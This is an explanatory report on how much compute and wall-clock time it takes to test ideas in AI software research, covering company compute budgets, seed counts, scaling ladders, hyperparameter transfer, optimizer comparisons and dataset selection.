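# Experiment cost and feedback latency across kinds of AI software research

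## What AI software research consists of and what its experiments use up

AI software research aims to get more capable or cheaper AI systems out of a given stock of computer chips. It covers the design of models, the data and algorithms that train them, the programs around them and the code that runs them for users. Progress has been fast, though nobody can measure it well. A best guess in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is that the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

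Researchers find most of these improvements by experiment. They change one thing, train or run a model with the change, and compare the result with the unchanged version. This can take minutes on one chip or months on thousands, and much of the difference depends on which part of the system they change.

### Where software can improve a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, which adjusts the weights over trillions of words so that the model predicts each next fragment better. A typical idea for improving pretraining is to filter spam and boilerplate out of the text so that the model learns more from the same amount of training. To test this, a researcher has to train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered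 text.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Reasoning models came from the post-training idea of rewarding a model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems and letting it write out long working before it answers.

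Scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed. For example, the scaffolding of an agent that repairs software might run the project's tests after every edit and paste the error messages back into the prompt so that the model can try again. Researchers can test whether this helps without training anything.

Inference means running a finished model, and research on inference efficiency tries to make each answer cheaper or faster to produce. One common technique stores the weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The chip then moves half as much data and can do about twice as many operations per second. The researcher mainly has to check that the answers have not got worse.

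These kinds of research overlap. RL training spends much of its compute generating rollouts, which is inference, so a faster way of running models also makes RL experiments cheaper. Reasoning models, in turn, produce longer answers and cost more to serve.

### Units of cost and units of progress

A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Companies rent GPU-hours, and research teams have a limited supply of them. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. The number of FLOP in a training run measures how much calculation it involves, regardless of which chips perform it.

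Converting between FLOP and GPU-hours requires a chip's top speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed a real job reaches. The Nvidia H100, a standard chip of recent years, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining on a close relative of that chip, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% utilisation, an H100 does roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. At $2 an hour, a small experiment of 10¹⁹ FLOP then takes about 11 GPU-hours and costs $22. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes about 11 million GPU-hours and costs about $22 million.

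An experiment uses up time as well as money. Its turnaround, also called feedback latency, is the wall-clock time from deciding to test an idea to having a result that someone can act on. Ten thousand GPUs would take about 47 days to complete that run of 10²⁵ FLOP. More chips would shorten the wait, up to a point.

During pretraining, researchers mostly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For finished models they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. Both kinds of score shift somewhat when a researcher repeats the same experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. This run-to-run noise can hide a small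 improvement or make one appear where there is none.

A two-point gain on one benchmark is hard to compare with a two-point gain on another, so researchers often convert gains into a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If the old recipe reaches some score with 10²¹ FLOP and the new one reaches it with half as much, the multiplier is 2. A company can then use half the compute to reach the same score, or use the full 10²¹ FLOP to train a model that would have needed twice as much under the old recipe. Epoch AI's newsletter calls the product of the multiplier and the actual compute "effective compute".

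This measure depends on which compute is counted, and it may also depend on the size of the run. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That gives a multiplier of about 30, but only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers can't determine the full-size value of a scale-dependent improvement like this from a single small experiment.

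If an idea involves no training, its benefit needs a further conversion to be expressed as training compute. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same benefit as various enhancements to a finished model. Their rough estimates for a single technique were usually between 5-fold and 30-fold. Work on inference efficiency is not meant to change capability, so the cost per answer at equal quality is a more natural measure for it.

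### How a company divides its compute

An AI developer uses its chips mainly to serve users, to train the models it will release, and to do all the work that comes before that training, including experiments. For a long time outsiders could only guess how much of the computing went to this last category, because companies seldom publish the breakdown.

Epoch AI's first estimate covered OpenAI in 2024 and put final training runs, the ones that produce the released versions of models, at about a tenth of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took "multiple" to mean two, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024, which together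 with the $3 billion for training makes $5 billion for R&D. It estimated that the final runs cost roughly $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. For that model it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, and the middle of those ranges comes to about 185 million GPU-hours, or nearly $400 million.

Figures from one company in one year may not be typical, but more became available in January 2026, when two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs independently. They divided each model's training FLOP by the chip's speed and the assumed utilisation to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by the rental price. Because companies spend the money some months before a release, Denain and Wu matched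 each spending window to the models released one quarter later. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, sampling different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts.

| Company | Spending window | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
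| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The individual percentages are uncertain. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, its R&D total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid to outside compute providers. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for their assumption about RL utilisation, 5 to 20% in the text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make the final runs more expensive. None of these uncertainties comes close to overturning the main result, that final runs account for a minority of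 the spending at all three companies.

The remaining 77 to 90% of spending covers experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because research jobs leave chips idle more often due to crashes, debugging and gaps between runs.

Developers spend so much before the main run because they want to be sure they have the algorithm right before committing to a long and costly pretraining run, according to a podcast remark by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Small tests alone can't assure them of this. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so some of the checking has to happen on big, expensive models.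 Companies behind the frontier should need less of it, because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's share is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Serving users has taken a growing share of OpenAI's compute spending. In 2024, about three-quarters of that spending went to R&D. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split between R&D and inference at roughly even. Audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained suggest a somewhat higher share for R&D. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, a ratio of about 64 to 36. Those payments cover only one supplier, and both may include things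 other than compute. R&D's share in 2025 seems to have been between half and two-thirds.

Anthropic also put most of its 2025 compute spending into research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its compute bill has grown quickly since then. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the company spent on anything else.

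### Why automation makes the cost of experiments matter more

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. Companies have already handed a good deal of the labour to AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but concludes that carrying out research now takes "almost nothing in human time", though it still requires compute.

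Suppose a test takes two days of a researcher's time, at $1,000 a day, and 500 GPU-hours at $2 each. The total is $3,000, and halving the GPU-hours would save a sixth of it. If an agent does the researcher's part for $50, the total falls to $1,050, nearly all of it for compute, and halving the GPU-hours would save almost half. Compute also becomes a larger share of turnaround time. A six-hour run adds little to two days of programming, but if the programming takes ten minutes, the run takes up almost the entire cycle.

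Computing power also limits the number of tests a company can run. With a million GPU-hours a month for experiments, it can run 2,000 tests of 500 GPU-hours each or ten of 100,000, however many proposals its agents write. It can buy more chips, and OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the contracts and construction can take years. Some of the capacity that Anthropic has ordered starts only between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini. Another copy of an agent can start work within seconds if a chip is free to run it, but agents run on the same fleet of chips as their experiments.

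The compute needed for a given discovery is not fixed. Faster training code reduces the compute each test uses, and a researcher who picks experiments well needs fewer of them. Anthropic counts that kind of judgement as a human advantage for now. One of the main disputes in forecasts of automated research is how far choosing experiments well can make up for having less compute.

Anyone who plans AI software research, or has to judge a forecast about it, needs to know how many GPU-hours and days it takes to test an idea at each stage. They also need to know when a proxy (a smaller model, a shorter run or a simpler score used in place of the result that matters) gives the wrong answer, and what protects against that. Two further questions are what automated researchers have achieved where tests take little compute and are easy to score, and what happens on longer projects where tests take a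 lot of compute and are hard to score. It also matters which ideas agents short of compute would choose, since they may favour ideas that are easy to test over those worth most (streetlight bias). That choice affects the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

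## How to work out what it costs to test an idea

A single training run seldom settles whether an idea works. The researcher needs an unchanged version to compare it with, has to repeat both with different seeds in case the difference is luck, and may have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, since some improvements grow or shrink with scale. Evaluation, labour and failed jobs come on top:

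cost of a decision = (cost of one run × variants × seeds × model sizes) + evaluation + labour + failed jobs

The variants include the unchanged version. Bigger models cost more per run, so in practice you add up the costs for each model size instead of multiplying by the number of sizes.

### The cost of one training run

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. The length of its training is the number of tokens it processes, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of training compute is

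training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. To predict one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per weight. The estimate leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part is small when the texts are short, and it was about 2% of the total in the pretraining run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. If a model sends each token through only a fraction of its weights, the estimate counts only those active weights.

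To convert FLOP to dollars, we assume that each chip does 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful FLOP a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chip time | 83 GPU-hours | 408,000 GPU-hours |
| Cost | $210 | $1 million |
| Wall-clock time | 10 hours on 8 chips | 17 days on 1,000 chips |

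The large model has 70 times as many parameters and trains on 70 times as many tokens, so it costs 4,900 times as much to train. When researchers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, as here, doubling the size of a model quadruples the cost of a run.

Both assumptions are a little optimistic. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak, compared with 25% in the earlier conversions. Meta reached 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), but many teams do worse. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes a family of Turkish legal models, reports only about 19 to 21% on H100s, which would double the GPU-hours in the table. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the hourly price at $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price at $3.53. At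 20% of peak speed and the advertised price, the small run would cost nearly $600 instead of $210.

### From a run to a decision

Suppose a researcher wants to know how strictly to filter spam out of the training text, and compares no filter with three strengths of filter. The researcher trains each of the four variants with three seeds at 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. One run at each size takes 21, 83 and 333 GPU-hours, or about 438 in total, so the 12 combinations of variant and seed take about 5,250. Evaluating the 36 models at two GPU-hours each adds 72. With 10% more for failed jobs, the total is about 5,850 GPU-hours, or $14,600. Three days of the researcher's time at $1,000 a day bring it to $17,600, about 85 times the compute cost of a single 1-billion-parameter run.

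Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives measured figures for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the company trained and released openly. The team ran more than 100 ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, which took 115,200 GPU-hours. Its standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. This took eight H100s about a day and a half, or nearly 300 GPU-hours, compared with the 188 we would estimate from the assumptions above. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, and a restart and some debugging took another 46,080.

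By this count the main run used 63% of the compute, compared with the 10 to 23% of R&D spending that Denain and Wu estimated for final runs at three AI companies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hugging Face counted the work on one model and started from a recipe that had already worked for the previous model, while the companies' totals include research on ideas that never reached a release.

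The right allowance for failed jobs is hard to estimate, partly because a job that stops early may already have produced a useful result. On the cluster that *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes, which served a single language-model project, failed jobs took 0.3% of the GPU time and jobs that users cancelled took 73.5%. Some of those users had presumably seen what they needed. Machines can also waste time without failing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow or unevenly loaded workers wasted 10.4% of the GPU-hours on one set of production clusters. An allowance of 10% therefore seems reasonable for routine experiments, though a new and untried training setup probably needs more.

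Researchers can test several ideas in the same runs, which reduces the compute needed for each decision. In a factorial experiment, they switch several changes on and off in a balanced set of combinations, then compare the average result of the runs with each change to the average of the runs without it. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used 16 combinations and two seeds, so all 32 runs helped estimate the effect of every change. Testing each change separately with the same precision would have taken 32 runs per change. Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused an improvement. A balanced design mostly avoids this problem, but it takes more compute up front, and some effects of changes in combination can still be mistaken for the effect of a single change.

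### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of repeats depends on the run-to-run noise and on the size of the improvement that the researcher hopes to detect. A standard formula gives the number for each variant:

seeds ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ improvement)² ≈ 15.7 × (noise ÷ improvement)²

The noise is the standard deviation of the final score across seeds. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

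*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on small budgets, works this out for noise of 5 percentage points, roughly what Verma saw between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per variant, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The number of seeds is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the seeds needed.

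Pretraining loss is steadier. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five small models of 300 million parameters that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss. At that noise level, detecting an improvement of 0.02 takes 3 seeds per variant, 0.01 takes 11 and 0.005 takes 43. The noise in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* was only 0.0036, so about two seeds would be enough to detect 0.01. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of seeds when the answer is this small, because two or three runs give a poor estimate of the noise. Even with six runs, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) treats its seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The formula also assumes a single planned comparison, so a researcher who picks the best of many noisy results needs more evidence.

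The cost of repetition rises quickly with model size. Sixteen seeds for each of two variants make 32 runs, which cost about $6,700 at the price of the small run and $33 million at the price of the large one. This helps explain why researchers seldom repeat large runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls independent repeats uncommon even for models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and points to two recent comparisons with a single run per method.

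Reducing the noise can be cheaper than adding seeds. Verma found that a training setup that stored weights as 4-bit numbers had about a third of the noise of the 16-bit version, which cut the seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. A larger test set also helps. With a score near 50%, the choice of questions leaves an uncertainty of about 4.4 points either way for 500 questions and 3.1 for 1,000. But more questions can't remove the differences between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), those differences were about twice as large as the sampling noise.

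Instead of repeating runs, researchers can save compute by measuring how much the score varies between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Verma warns against using this figure in the seeds formula, because it measures something else. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained sets of 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and data orders. They found that benchmark scores that varied a lot between checkpoints also tended to vary a lot between runs. I think checkpoint variation can show which benchmarks are unsteady, but working out how many seeds to use takes at least a few repeated runs.

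### Where the waiting time goes

Turnaround has five parts: writing the code, waiting in a queue for chips, running the experiment, evaluating the result and interpreting it. Suppose that a test of the small model takes 8 hours to code, 2 in the queue, 10.4 to run, 1 to evaluate and 2 to interpret, with the unchanged version training at the same time on another eight chips. The total is 23.4 hours. If an AI agent writes the code in ten minutes, the total falls to 15.6 hours, so a 48-fold speedup in coding makes the whole cycle only 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 15.4 hours. If the agent also evaluated and interpreted the result instantly, queueing and running would still take 12.4 hours.

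The queue can be much longer than this. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) studied a university cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. With a two-day queue, the example takes about 69 hours, and the faster coding saves only 11% of that time. Even a team with money can't always avoid the queue by renting GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

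Some of the waiting is avoidable. The university cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity overall, even while jobs queued. Users reserved whole GPUs for jobs that needed a fraction of one, and only about a fifth of them estimated the running time to within a factor of two, which made jobs hard to schedule. A team can also shorten the running time by spreading a job over more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data. A poor choice of machines on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

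### Why more chips cannot always replace more time

Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Twelve one-day tests can all finish in a day if they are independent and there are enough chips, but if each test depends on the result of the one before, they take twelve days however many chips the team has.

A team can sometimes get around this by testing every combination at once, but that takes much more compute. Suppose a training recipe has four settings with three options each, and a test takes one day. A researcher who settles one setting a day needs 12 runs over four days. Finishing in one day means running all 81 combinations in parallel, which takes 6,750 GPU-hours instead of 1,000 with the small run described above. The full search may find a combination that the step-by-step search misses, but it covers only options chosen in advance. A researcher who works in sequence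 can learn from a surprising result and try an option that wasn't in the original plan.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models and human experts choose experiments, therefore limits both kinds of resource. Each participant has one H100, runs one experiment at a time and must stop after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. A participant who is twice as efficient reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip, but might not be able to reach it in the original time with half the hardware.

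### Comparing kinds of research

Five quantities let researchers compare tests in different areas. Costs are in GPU-hours or dollars, and noise matters relative to the improvements that researchers hope to find. The distance from proxy to target includes how much more compute the real system uses than the test, and any difference between the test score and the result that matters. For example, the large model above uses 4,900 times as much compute as a test on the small one.

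A large gap between the first two columns means a decision takes many runs, often because of noise. A low cost per decision helps less if the last column shows a long distance, since the team may need a second, more expensive test before it can act. The cells are blank because the figures have to come from the evidence on each area.

| Kind of research | Cost of a run | Cost of a decision | Turnaround | Noise | Distance from proxy to target |
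|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | | | | | |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | | | | | |
| Scaffolding | | | | | |
| Inference efficiency | | | | | |

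## Testing a pretraining idea

Teams can seldom afford to train the full-sized model twice, with and without a change, so they test a pretraining idea on much smaller models and use the results to predict its effect at full size. They usually start with one cheap comparison, repeat it at several larger sizes, and finish with a test that is itself expensive.

### From a small run to a full-sized one

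Suppose a team plans to train a model with 70 billion parameters and wants to know whether a new kind of layer would improve it. The team first trains two small models, one with the new layer and one without, and usually drops the idea if the new layer does worse. If it keeps the idea, it trains both versions at several sizes, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, in a series called a scaling ladder. With 20 tokens per parameter and the same chip speed as in the earlier examples, this ladder takes about 440 GPU-hours for each version and seed. Two versions with three seeds each take about 2,700 GPU-hours, or $6,600.

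The team then fits a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as training compute grows. A common form is

loss ≈ E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. A and the exponent α come from the fit, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute increases. With one curve for each version, the team can estimate each version's loss at full size. It can also calculate the compute multiplier by comparing how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss.

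Small errors in the loss become large errors in the multiplier. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that estimates of the exponent go as low as 0.05, at which a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. With that exponent and a loss of 3, an idea that saves 10% of the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.015. That is about twice the run-to-run noise of 0.008 from the earlier example, so detecting it takes about five seeds per version.

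The fitted curve can also have the wrong slope. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on bigger models rather than more data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Later work traced the error partly to the small sizes of Kaplan's models and to parameters that his team had left out of the count. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverge at larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that following the older rule at 2023 compute levels would have taken 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

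For this reason, teams confirm important changes in a larger run before they commit to the full run. In the example, a pair of runs at 10 billion parameters would take about 16,700 GPU-hours, six times as many as the whole ladder. Each run would still use a fiftieth of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter run.

OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 in this way. The work began about a year before the training run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a recorded discussion with the team. TIMEWELL reports that the team started with a configuration it knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. Transcript extracts in *GPT 4.5* mention "a number of very large de-risking runs". The team did this because, as Alex Paino said, many ideas look good only at small scale. His remark is evidence that the problem is common,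 but OpenAI has not said how many ideas failed in this way.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A ladder gives a fair comparison only if every model on it trains with suitable hyperparameters. These are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The best learning rate changes with model size, and a team can try dozens of values on a small model but not on one with 70 billion parameters.

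It changes because of how a layer works. Each output of a layer is a sum of contributions from all its inputs, and the number of inputs is the layer's width. Most language models train with a method called Adam or its variant AdamW, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. These small movements tend to push an output in the same direction, so their effects add up:

change in output ≈ learning rate × width

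If the width doubles and the learning rate stays the same, each step changes the outputs twice as much, and training can become unstable. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, sets the learning rate of each layer so that a step changes the outputs by about the same amount at every width. For the inner layers of a model trained with Adam, μP divides the learning rate by the same factor that multiplies the width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 512, the μP learning rate at a width of 4,096 is 0.001. The rule is different for other training methods.

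Qiu and colleagues tested μP by finding the best learning rate for models of width 128 and transferring it to models up to 32 times as wide. The wide models consistently reached a lower loss with μP than with an unscaled learning rate. For some training methods, however, the best learning rate still drifted as the models grew. The mathematics behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and finite ones can behave differently. Fixing the exact size of each update reduced the drift, as did splitting each layer's weights into blocks of constant size. Weight decay needed a separate scaling rule, and dividing it by the width worked well. Qiu and colleagues warn that μP may still need a correction when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

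Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate them with a fitted formula. Wen, Hall and colleagues did this with 12 combinations of model size and amount of data in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). To check the formula, they ran a full search of AdamW's settings on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, a difference equivalent to about 2% of the compute under the sensitivity given above.

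### Weak baselines and the dispute over optimizers

AdamW is an optimizer, the rule that turns the errors in each training step into changes to the weights. Many papers propose optimizers that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten of these alternatives on models of 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept the best value, and continued until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003.

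Much of the claimed speedup came from poor settings for AdamW. Several of the earlier papers had taken its learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a much older model. Changing only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which is as large as the speedup claimed for many of the new optimizers. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while an alternative called Lion needed about 0.6.

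After careful tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW and no longer improved benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

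The amount of data also affected the ranking. Muon led when the models trained on one to four times the Chinchilla amount (about 20 tokens per parameter), but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times that amount. Stopping runs early to save compute was also misleading, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross when developers lower the learning rate, as they usually do towards the end of training.

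Qiu and colleagues suspected that the advantage shrank because of poor settings at the larger sizes. They tuned Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate with μP and the weight decay with width. The advantage over AdamW stayed near 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left both settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's advantage fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

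This seems a plausible explanation for at least part of the decline. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have run with worse settings at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues checked all four optimizers at larger sizes by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and neither change helped. But they trained on only the Chinchilla amount of data and used smaller batches (fewer tokens per step), so the two studies differ in more than their scaling rules. Moonshot has trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using a variant of Muon, so the method can work at full size. Without a matching AdamW run, though, nobody can tell how much compute it saved.

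A team that sees an idea's advantage shrink on its own ladder should therefore check the settings at the larger sizes before dropping the idea. This check may take more compute than the original comparison. Trying every combination of three learning rates and three weight decays for each of two optimizers takes 18 runs, or about 6,000 GPU-hours at 2 billion parameters.

### How well small runs choose between datasets

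Choosing data is a more favourable case, because a team can usually change the text while keeping the model and its settings the same. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (*DataDecide*, 2025) measured how often small runs correctly indicate which of two datasets is better. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. To save compute, they stopped the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost around $2 million at $2.50 an hour.

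The 25 datasets make 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues defined the winner as the dataset whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models predicted the winner about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training a 150-million-parameter model uses about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model, or 9 GPU-hours instead of about 420 by the arithmetic of the earlier examples.

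An 80% success rate means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 pairs. Many of these probably involve datasets of nearly equal quality, where the wrong choice makes little difference. Even the 1-billion-parameter scores varied by as much as 2 percentage points between seeds for some datasets, so it may also be uncertain which dataset is better in a few of the pairs.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to a ladder of model sizes, and none gave more correct decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. In principle, a ladder can reveal that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Many curves did cross, but it was hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. With only a few noisy points per curve, errors in the fit may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra information.

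The choice of score made a larger difference. Small models predicted the results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute, but could hardly predict those on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two programming benchmarks, the small models solved too few problems for a comparison. Measuring the probability they gave to the correct solution, instead of how many problems they solved, raised the share of correct decisions from little better than chance to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

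Partly trained models were also more useful in these data comparisons than in the optimizer comparisons. A checkpoint from the middle of a larger run predicted the winner about as well as a finished smaller run that had used the same compute. Stopping a data comparison early is therefore less risky than stopping an optimizer comparison early.

The study covers a smaller jump in compute than most real decisions involve. Its target took about 44 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter test, while the 70-billion-parameter example takes 4,900 times the compute of a 1-billion-parameter test. Nobody has published a comparable study with dozens of datasets at 70 billion parameters, presumably because of the cost. At $1 million a run, 25 datasets with three seeds each would cost $75 million.

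### Gains that grow with scale

If two versions have scaling curves with different exponents, the compute multiplier grows or shrinks as the models get larger. The best-known example is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues measured. Epoch AI's figures from their study are 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, which implies that the advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A revised version of the paper gives similar figures, about 8-fold and 29-fold, at two levels of loss.

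These experiments were very small. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. The runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷. An H100 can do 10¹⁸ FLOP in about 42 minutes at the speed in the earlier examples.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from these runs to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models of 2023. They estimated that, at that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers brought a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes they considered a 2.6-fold gain. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

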